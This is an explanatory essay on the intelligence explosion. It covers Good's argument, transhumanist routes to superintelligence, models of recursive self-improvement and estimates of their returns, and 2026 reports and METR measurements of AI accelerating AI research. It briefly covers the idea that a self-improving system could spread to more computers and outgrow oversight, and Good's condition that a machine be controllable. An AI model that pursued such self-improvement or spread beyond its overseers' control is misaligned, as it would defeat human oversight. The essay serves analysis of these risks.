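# The intelligence explosion: the forms transhumanists describe, and whether one would bring the others

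## What an intelligence explosion is and the forms transhumanists give it

An intelligence explosion is a process in which smarter minds create still smarter minds at an increasing pace. The statistician I. J. Good described one driven by machines in 1959 and again, more fully, in 1965. Later writers suggested that an explosion might also start from human brains copied into computers, from people with altered genes or better drugs, or from people joined closely to machines and to one another. Much of the thinking about these other routes comes from transhumanists.

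Transhumanism is the movement that holds that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Its aims range from ending ageing to raising intelligence. The movement's FAQ, *What is Transhumanism?*, which Nick Bostrom, Max More, Anders Sandberg and others began writing in 1998, treats the present human species as an early phase of a longer development. It defines a superintelligence as a mind that can radically outperform the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills, and says that many transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves. That wish helps explain why transhumanist lists of routes to superintelligence go well beyond AI. Building a smarter machine would not make a person superintelligent, so someone with that hope would need an implant, an improved brain or a way to transfer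 their mind to a computer.

### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, remarked that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the remark into an argument. It goes like this:

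1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, the machines it could design include some that are better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the successor's successor.

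Good only implies the second half of step 3 and all of step 4 in his short paragraph. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells them out in *The Singularity* and adds a condition Good left unstated, that each machine in turn must actually do what it is capable of.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him sometimes leave out that condition. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on it.

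Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his steps do not establish this. In step 3, the machine surpasses any one person, but people design machines in teams. Thousands of engineers with decades of accumulated work behind them might still out-design a machine that no single engineer could match. Running many copies of the machine would remove the team's advantage, but this adds an assumption to the argument, though not a far-fetched one.

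A harder problem is that the argument doesn't specify how large each improvement must be. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, its successor 1.5 and the next 1.75, so that each gain is half the one before. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as the argument requires, but the scores never get past 2. The argument also doesn't specify how quickly the improvements must come. All four steps would hold even if a century passed between each machine and the next, which would be too slow to call an explosion.

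### From one superhuman mind to a runaway

A superhuman mind, however it came about, starts an intelligence explosion only if its ability feeds back into making the next mind. For example, a drug that sharpened every chemist's memory would start one only if the chemists used their sharper memories to find a better drug, and then used that drug to find a better one again.

An intelligence explosion needs what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making minds that people or machines can improve so that it yields more intelligent minds. He says ordinary reproduction does not obviously qualify, since better sex does not produce more intelligent children. According to a New Atlantis report on one of his talks, he puts brain emulation in the same class. A better scan of a brain makes the copy more faithful but no more intelligent, so an explosion among emulated minds would need some further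 way of improving the copies.

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the closed loop, in which a system uses its own ability to improve that ability, again and again. Whether the loop runs away depends on how much each round of improvement buys. The simplest model that captures this has two quantities. Let C be all the research that anyone has so far put into making the minds in question better. Let S be their capability, measured by how much research they get through in a month. With the units chosen so that the constants drop out, two equations connect them:

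S = C^r

dC/dt = S

In the first equation, capability grows with accumulated research. The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of accumulated research. In the second equation, capability produces new research, which adds to the accumulated total and so raises capability further.

Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. For S to double, C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the minds doing that research are twice as productive as they were at the same stage of the previous doubling, so the time is multiplied by 2^(1/r) and divided by 2.

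If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these times:

| Doubling of capability | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| All of the first ten (about a thousandfold) | 40 months | 10 years | 1,023 years |

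Whether doublings speed up or slow down depends on whether r is above or below 1. When r is exactly 1, capability doubles at a constant pace, which is ordinary exponential growth. When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which is called hyperbolic growth. In the right-hand column, every improvement also goes straight back into research, yet capability rises by only the same fixed amount each year. Recursive self-improvement is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in this model.

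The parameter r measures the balance between the feedback, which speeds research up, and the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find, which slows it down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames the question about AI this way. Growth economists usually split r into two parts, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise writes it as a ratio, λ/β. Broadly, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how steeply the difficulty of further progress rises. The simple model sets λ at 1. The same paper considers it plausible that r for AI software is high enough for hyperbolic growth, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

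The equations leave out two things that matter in practice, and the first is a ceiling on growth. At r = 2 the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months, which is physically impossible. Real growth would slow as it approached limits on energy, materials, experiments or the efficiency of any possible program. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, therefore includes the distance to such limits in its model. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, thought limits ruled out an intelligence explosion altogether. In *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by Zorpette, Horgan and others for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he objected that exponential growth consumes resources exponentially and that resources always run out. He is right that growth can't continue forever, but his argument doesn't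 show how many doublings would come before the limit, and ten would already be a thousandfold change. Hawkins did expect machines more intelligent than people, possibly soon, but he didn't expect their intelligence to grow in a runaway process.

The value of r also doesn't determine the starting speed, so the 12 months in the table are an assumption. If the first doubling took 50 years, as it might in a process that had to wait for children to grow up, the second would still take 35 years at r = 2.

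The starting speed also explains why current definitions differ slightly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines the event as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. If a company replaced a few hundred human researchers with a million tireless AI researchers, progress would speed up sharply. For a time it might meet that definition even if r were below 1 and each doubling took longer than the one before. Under the stricter definition, which requires an increasing pace, this would be a very large jump but not an explosion.

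### Faster minds and better minds

Capability in the model can rise because minds think better or because they think faster, and writers on the subject have long distinguished the two. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a higher clock speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at great speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which minds run ever faster because faster processors make faster designers, who produce the next processors sooner.

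The distinction between a faster mind and a better one is less sharp than the dog example suggests. *What is Transhumanism?* draws the same distinction but then qualifies it, because a person who lived long enough, made no mistakes and had enough scrap paper could in principle carry out any computation. The difference may hardly matter in a race between research projects, since a mind of ordinary quality that does a year's work in an afternoon will beat most rivals to most results that ordinary minds can reach. It matters for results that ordinary minds could not reach at any speed, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

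### The lists of routes

Good wrote only about machines. Vinge did most to spread the idea that there are several routes to an intelligence explosion, and he listed them at least three times. His 1993 essay, first presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, names four means by which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. In 2008 he contributed five scenarios to the IEEE Spectrum issue, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduced in Vinge's own words. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk at an AI conference, gives four paths that are not quite the same as those in the 1993 essay.

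| Route | 1993 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI in computers | yes | yes | yes |
| Individuals coupled to computers through close interfaces | yes | yes | yes |
| Large computer networks together with the people who use them | yes | yes | yes |
| Biological improvement of the human brain | yes | yes | no |
| Networks of tiny processors embedded everywhere ("Digital Gaia") | no | yes | yes |

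Vinge called the second of these intelligence amplification, or IA, which means raising human ability by coupling people to computers and networks instead of building a separate machine mind. In 1993 he thought it very likely a much easier route than pure AI. He was less optimistic about biology. In the first essay he observed that the other three means all depend on improvements in computer hardware, which had followed a steady curve for decades, and by 2010 he wrote that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs". Others disagreed. The investor Esther Dyson said in the 2008 IEEE Spectrum issue that the singularity that interested her would come from biology, and the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce has argued for a "biointelligence explosion", in which enhanced humans keep improving their own genes and brains.

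These lists give ways to get a superhuman mind, but not necessarily an explosion. Vinge connected the two in a single sentence, saying that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, he could see no reason why that progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". For AI, this is Good's argument in brief. For a worldwide network of people and databases, it is much less obvious what the next, smarter network would be, or how the first would build it. Vinge conceded in 2008 that a superhuman internet might leave people arguing over whether anything had happened.

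Other transhumanist writers add whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. None of the three lists includes it as a separate item. *What is Transhumanism?* calls it uploading and counts it among the ways to create a superintelligence, by uploading a human intellect and then accelerating and enhancing it. In the 2008 special report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also listed it, alongside brain-computer interfaces and genetic engineering. Vinge mentioned uploads in 2010, but only as one of the human-centred possibilities that enthusiasts had been concentrating on.

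More recent researchers, not all of them transhumanists, have instead divided the AI route more finely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* separates advances in hardware from advances in software (better data, algorithms, code and research processes) and focuses on an explosion through software alone. Hardware advances divide further into designing better chips and making more of them. The distinction matters because the feedback loops run at different speeds, since a program can rewrite code in minutes but a chip factory takes years to build.

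### Three meanings of "singularity"

Many of these writers say "singularity" where others say "intelligence explosion", but the two are not the same. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, sorts the uses of "singularity" into three schools, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Kurzweil's school means accelerating change. As evidence, Kurzweil takes long trends, such as the falling price of computation and the rising speed of gene sequencing, and projects them forward to a singularity in 2045. A growing number of engineers could keep such a trend going for a long time without being any smarter than earlier generations. Rapid technological progress can also be confused with an intelligence explosion. In surveys that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarises, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it is that technological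 progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An intelligence explosion would produce that result, but so might a large amount of cheap, tireless and merely competent machine labour.

For Vinge, the word "singularity" marks a limit on foresight. He described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not write convincingly about characters more intelligent than themselves. He also insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching singularity in human affairs as early as the 1950s, but Vinge objected that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge thought, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly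 absorbed". He suggested this might happen if nobody managed to automate hardware design, so that hardware stopped improving and the loop of runaway self-improvement never started.

Good's explosion is the third meaning, which Chalmers adopts as the core sense of "singularity", whether or not a speed explosion comes with it or anything goes to infinity. This sense includes no claim about what people can foresee. Good did add that the change would be unimaginable, and he declined to guess on what principles the later machines would work, but his argument doesn't depend on either remark. *What is Transhumanism?* states that unpredictability is logically distinct from abruptness and needs a separate argument. For example, a beginner at chess cannot foresee a champion's moves but can foresee quite well who will win. To keep these ideas apart, it is best to use "singularity" for the wider and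 looser idea of a change so great that nobody can foresee what follows, and "intelligence explosion" for the mechanism.

### The follow-on claim

Some transhumanists hold that once an intelligence explosion occurs in one form, the other forms soon follow. If the first explosion were in AI, for example, they would expect explosions not long after among uploaded minds, people with enhanced brains, and people linked closely to machines.

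A more familiar claim is that the number of routes makes a first explosion more likely. Vinge gave the variety of means as a reason for confidence in 1993, and in 2010 he called the breadth of projects one of the strongest arguments for expecting a singularity. *What is Transhumanism?* makes the same point about the powerful technologies in general: if one path is blocked, people can try another. This claim is about the chance of a first explosion, while the follow-on claim is about what happens after one. Either could be true without the other. Suppose that all the routes were promising, but whoever succeeded first shut the others down. The variety of routes would have made an explosion more likely, but no others would have followed. Or suppose that only AI could start the first explosion, but a superintelligent AI then perfected uploading and gene editing and gave people the means to start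 explosions of their own. The follow-on claim would then be true even though there was only one route to the first explosion.

Vinge noticed that the second question was separate. After arguing from the breadth of projects, he asked what would happen if most or all of the approaches succeeded, and whether all the possible varieties of mind would come to exist or the "first-movers" would block them, but he left this open. He also described the paths as "concurrent and interacting", but he was referring to the period before any explosion, when progress in AI helps people who build interfaces and vice versa.

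*What is Transhumanism?* comes nearer to asserting that one explosion would bring the others. It predicts that once there is both superintelligence and nanotechnology, meaning manufacture with atomic precision, a very wide range of special applications "will follow swiftly". But these applications need not be explosions. If a superintelligent AI scanned human brains and ran the copies for customers who wanted to live longer, uploading would have followed AI as the FAQ predicts. For a second explosion, the uploads would have to design better uploads at an increasing pace, when the AI could already do that work better.

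## AI that improves its own software

Good never explained how a machine would design a better machine. The most direct way for an AI system to do so is to improve software, which requires no new chips or factories. Software here includes code, data, and the numbers in the finished model that were set during training.

An AI laboratory improves its software mainly by running experiments. Someone proposes a change, such as a new way to select training data, and writes the code to try it. The laboratory then trains one model with the change and one without it, compares the two, and decides whether to keep the change. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on automated AI research, much of this work is ordinary software engineering, which AI systems already do well.

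If AI systems took over the whole cycle, from proposing changes to judging the results, some of the changes they kept would make the next system more capable. Others would reduce the computing power it needed. If a change halved that requirement, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. Either way, the laboratory would get more research out of the hardware it already owned, and the extra research would go into finding the next change.

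Laboratories have automated part of this loop. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, AI agents write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the fully automated loop. In the broader sense, which doesn't require full automation, a laboratory where people and AI systems work together already has a weak form of it.

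### Seed AI and cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky gave the idea an early form in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits him with popularising, and possibly coining, the phrase "recursive self-improvement". He used the term "seed AI" for a program designed to understand, modify and improve itself. Such a program would need only enough skill at AI programming to make itself slightly better at it, and would not have to match people at everything.

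Yudkowsky pictured a seed AI that could read its own source code. A language model can't search itself for a line to fix in the same way, because its abilities lie in billions of numbers that nobody wrote. It can instead help train its successor, but each round then includes a training run that may take months, so improvements would come more slowly than they might in a seed AI. Improving the program that manages a model's tools or memory can be faster because it needs no retraining. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveyed research on systems that revise their own training data, tools or methods of updating. Such systems can keep useful changes, and in limited settings they have become better at producing further ones, but the survey found that no study had yet established reliably accelerating improvement.

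In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky considered how fast an intelligence explosion might proceed. He identified the main issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a mind gains, and can use for further improvement, when it works on improving how it thinks. He looked for evidence in human evolution, chess programs and the history of computer hardware. For example, a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in layout, yet people can do vastly more. That difference came from natural selection, a process that involves no understanding of brains, so Yudkowsky thought the returns on improving minds were unlikely to run out near the human level.

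This evidence is indirect. Much of what people can do comes from knowledge that earlier generations handed down, and a human raised alone would not build a rocket. So part of the gap between the two species comes from culture, and it is hard to say how much comes from the brain itself.

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission sets off more than one further fission on average and otherwise dies away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this idea mathematically, using a reproduction number to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In this model, the number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid while the number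 stays below 1. The speed of progress in a single year is therefore only weak evidence for or against a runaway.

Yudkowsky also argued that a system that fed its improvements back into itself would probably either fizzle out or run away, because steady growth would require a very exact rate of diminishing returns. The growth model supports him only in part. Growth is perfectly steady only when r is exactly 1, but when r is close to 1, growth speeds up or slows down gradually. At r = 0.9 the tenth doubling takes twice as long as the first, and at r = 1.1 it takes a little over half as long. Anywhere in that range, a laboratory could go through all ten doublings with its pace changing by no more than a factor of two.

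### Whether one project could pull away

Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that a takeoff could be fast, taking weeks or less, and local, with a single project outgrowing the rest of the world. He thought a few deep insights into how minds work would matter most. The team that found the last of these might then have a system that could improve itself, spread to more computers, and work out whatever it lacked without trading with anyone.

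Hanson accepted that machines could speed up growth enormously, and thought the world economy might one day double in weeks or months. But he objected to the idea that one project could do it alone. He held that a capable mind depends on a huge stock of particular knowledge and tools, and that progress comes from many small contributions by firms that buy, copy and build on each other's work. A lone project would have to improve all of those parts faster than everyone else combined. Companies have long made tools for making better tools, and they usually sell them or see rivals imitate them.

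The disagreement therefore depends on how big the most important advances are and how quickly they leak to competitors. Events since 2008 don't settle the first point. One general method, training a large network on a large amount of data, has produced ability in law, chemistry and programming all at once. That is closer to Yudkowsky's few deep insights than to a slow accumulation of separate parts. But the method needs text that millions of people wrote and the labour of thousands of engineers, which is much more like what Hanson described.

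On leaks, Hanson has done better so far, since the leading companies have stayed close in ability. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the research group Epoch AI scored the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic about equally in November 2026. This could change if the companies share less. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the company would not share exactly what was speeding up its research, partly because this might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If a laboratory's best researchers are AI systems that it hasn't released, competitors can't hire them away or buy access to them. Hanson's argument depends on advances spreading between companies, and they have fewer ways to spread when the software loop runs inside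 one company.

### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r, the returns to research, from the recent history of AI. They first measure how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, which rises as AI needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Then they measure how fast research effort has grown, counting both staff and the computing power used in experiments. When both have grown at steady percentage rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This works because accumulated research then grows at the same rate as each year's research.

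Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort has also tripled each year, because staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Since the two rates are equal, r is 1, the border between slowing down and speeding up.

That result could easily have been different. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of efficiency growth by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Anson Ho (2026). Putting each of these into the same ratio gives a wide range for r:

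| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho | 10 times | 2.1 |

The first three rows cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and the last two cover the whole process of making a model. This difference accounts for some of the spread, but it also means there is no agreed quantity to measure.

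Estimates for other kinds of software are similar. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for several fields with longer records. Their central values ranged from roughly 0.8 for a chess program to more than 3 for programs that solve logical puzzles, and most were above 1. But a chess program does one narrow task, and it isn't clear that we can infer much from the returns to improving one about the returns to improving a general AI researcher.

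Estimates of efficiency gains also count improvements that don't come from better algorithms. Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually infer it from whatever improvement remains after they account for greater computing power. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of this measured progress is progress in data, ranging from better filtering of text to expensive new training material. The loop can continue if AI systems can produce such data, but if the data must come from people, more AI researchers would not bring the same gains.

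Gundlach and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that recent improvements have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case, in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to use it. In that case, capability on fixed hardware would rise for a while and then stop, however good the algorithms became. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reading more favorable to the loop. Laboratories may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed number of chips, they would have a reason to look for other methods, though nobody knows how much they would find.

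### How much progress one year might hold

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden turned these uncertainties into a forecast for a laboratory whose AI systems had just become able to do all of its research. They assumed this would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a middle value of 8, and they put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from better hardware and software together.

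The three-year figure doesn't depend on a runaway. The computing power used to train models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and efficiency about threefold, so software has supplied a little over two fifths of recent progress. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed there, one year would produce about 3.4 years' worth of progress at the old overall rate. Then r would be 1, and the whole gain would come from the initial jump. To reach ten years, either the jump would have to be much larger or progress would have to keep accelerating afterwards.

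The distinction matters for an intelligence explosion, but it may not matter much to someone worried about whether governments or safety researchers can keep up, since three years of change in a single year would be hard to manage whatever caused it. A middle value of 1.2 for r implies only a gentle increase in pace, with each doubling taking about 11% less time than the one before. Davidson and Houlden describe their probabilities as guesses, and their range for r runs from a clear slowdown to an extremely rapid explosion.

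### Whether experiments need more computing power

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the laboratory already had more ideas than it had chips to test them, adding researchers would mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas.

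How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists often represent the question with an equation like this one:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is effective research effort, L is the amount of research labour, and E is the computing power for experiments. Suppose all three start at 1, and L then grows without limit while E stays the same. The number ρ describes how easily labour can replace experiments. If ρ is −1, even infinitely many researchers can only double R. If ρ is −0.25, they can raise it at most sixteenfold, and if ρ is 0 or more, there is no limit. So a modest error in ρ is enough to change the prediction from a bottleneck that prevents an explosion to one that hardly matters for years.

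In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They collected figures on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the equation. The first version used total research computing power, and in it labour could easily replace computing power. The second allowed for the fact that experiments have to grow as the leading models grow, and in it more of one input was of little use without more of the other. They couldn't tell from the data which version was right.

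People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. A more capable AI could check code more carefully before a run, stop unpromising runs early, and learn more from small models. An algorithm that trains the same model with half the computing power would also let a laboratory run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The finding that algorithms behave differently at different scales counts against this reply. If an idea shows its value only in a very large model, testing it on a small one will not reveal much, and even a very capable AI would still need the large run.

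The most convincing evidence would come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing how much they achieve. They admit this would be expensive, and propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

Besides chips, uneven progress could hold the loop back, because AI systems may be much better at improving some parts of a model's training than others. Suppose that two stages of training each take half of the total computing power, and AI systems improve one stage until it needs almost none. The total then falls by about half and can't fall much further unless the other stage improves too. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, meaning a temporary acceleration that ends when the unimproved part takes up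 most of the computing power. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as with making code run faster, and less with choosing a model's overall design.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were publishing their own figures on AI doing AI research. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports several from Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with AI as without it.

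None of these numbers measures the speed of AI progress. Code can be longer without being better, and Anthropic says the figures probably overstate the gain. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. And if an engineer writes code four times faster but still waits three days for an experiment to finish, the research as a whole may hardly speed up.

Business Standard also describes a test in which AI agents carried out a whole research project. Anthropic gave them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week. The agents came close to solving it after a combined total of more than 800 hours of work. However, people had chosen the problem, and choosing a problem worth solving is one of the parts of research that AI systems have not taken over.

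In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude was said to lead, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Rating errors alone can't easily explain such a steep rise, but the figure shows how the company divides up its work, not how fast its models are improving.

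Hyperdimensional describes OpenAI's public goal as hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns", followed by a fully automated research workforce. In September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the intern stage. It defined an intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As with Anthropic's index, the company chose the definition and ran the test.

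Outside researchers found little to add to these accounts. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) noted that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The companies also don't systematically report how much of a model's improvement comes from an AI's ideas. That figure would be among the most useful for judging how far AI has taken over the work of improving itself.

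### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to work out whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In their model this happens when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

1. the returns to research, r
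2. how much research effort rises when AI capability rises
3. how much AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises

The simple growth model needs only the first of these quantities because it assumes that doubling AI capability doubles the research done. While people still do part of the work, doubling capability produces less than twice as much research, and the other two quantities account for the difference.

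They set r at 1, as above. For the third quantity they used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale, and found that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With those values, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. One point is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

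Nobody has measured how much each additional point of AI capability raises researchers' productivity, so the estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point adds about 9%. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably smaller. At 9% per point, doubling efficiency gives a laboratory about 50% more research effort, but at r = 1 it would need twice as much effort to keep up its pace.

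They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it appeared to be getting stronger. That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If r were 1.8 instead of 1, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, and 1.8 is well inside the published range. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. According to OpenAI, the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026, so the company at least considered AI labour worth paying for.

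### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The strongest later evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and where Cunningham also works. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff, data on training and computing power, and results for unreleased models. METR measured the speed of progress instead of asking people how productive they felt. It found that, on Anthropic's own index of test scores, the company had improved its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

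METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, where some thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, and the difference between 12 and 1.7 is a good reason to distrust such surveys.

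The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. Mowshowitz raises the possibility in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that part of the change reflects Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

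Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR also saw no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it said that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

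One would expect a near doubling of the pace in the early stages of an intelligence explosion, but also if AI had become a very useful research assistant and r were well below 1. METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, whereas r depends on how that speed changes as the easy improvements run out. A further rise in the pace over the next few years, without faster growth in staff or computing power, would be much better evidence of a runaway.

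### The dispute over thresholds

Under its safety rules, Anthropic treats a dramatic acceleration of AI progress as a warning sign. In its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, the company had found no sustained twofold speed-up, but its estimates had been rising. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

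METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company could not say this with confidence after METR's findings. His objection is reasonable, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2. The pace may not have doubled, but the evidence was no longer good enough to rule out that it had. In Anthropic's favour, METR's estimate included a more advanced internal model than the one Anthropic released, though Mowshowitz considers the two fairly close in ability.

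McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis in the following weeks. He noted METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

OpenAI reached a different verdict on its own model that month. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement. It was the first model with that rating that the company had released to the public. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework had defined "High" as equivalent to giving every one of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A higher level, "Critical", covered fully automated AI research. The two companies' decisions do not necessarily conflict, since a laboratory could give every researcher such an assistant and still not double its pace.

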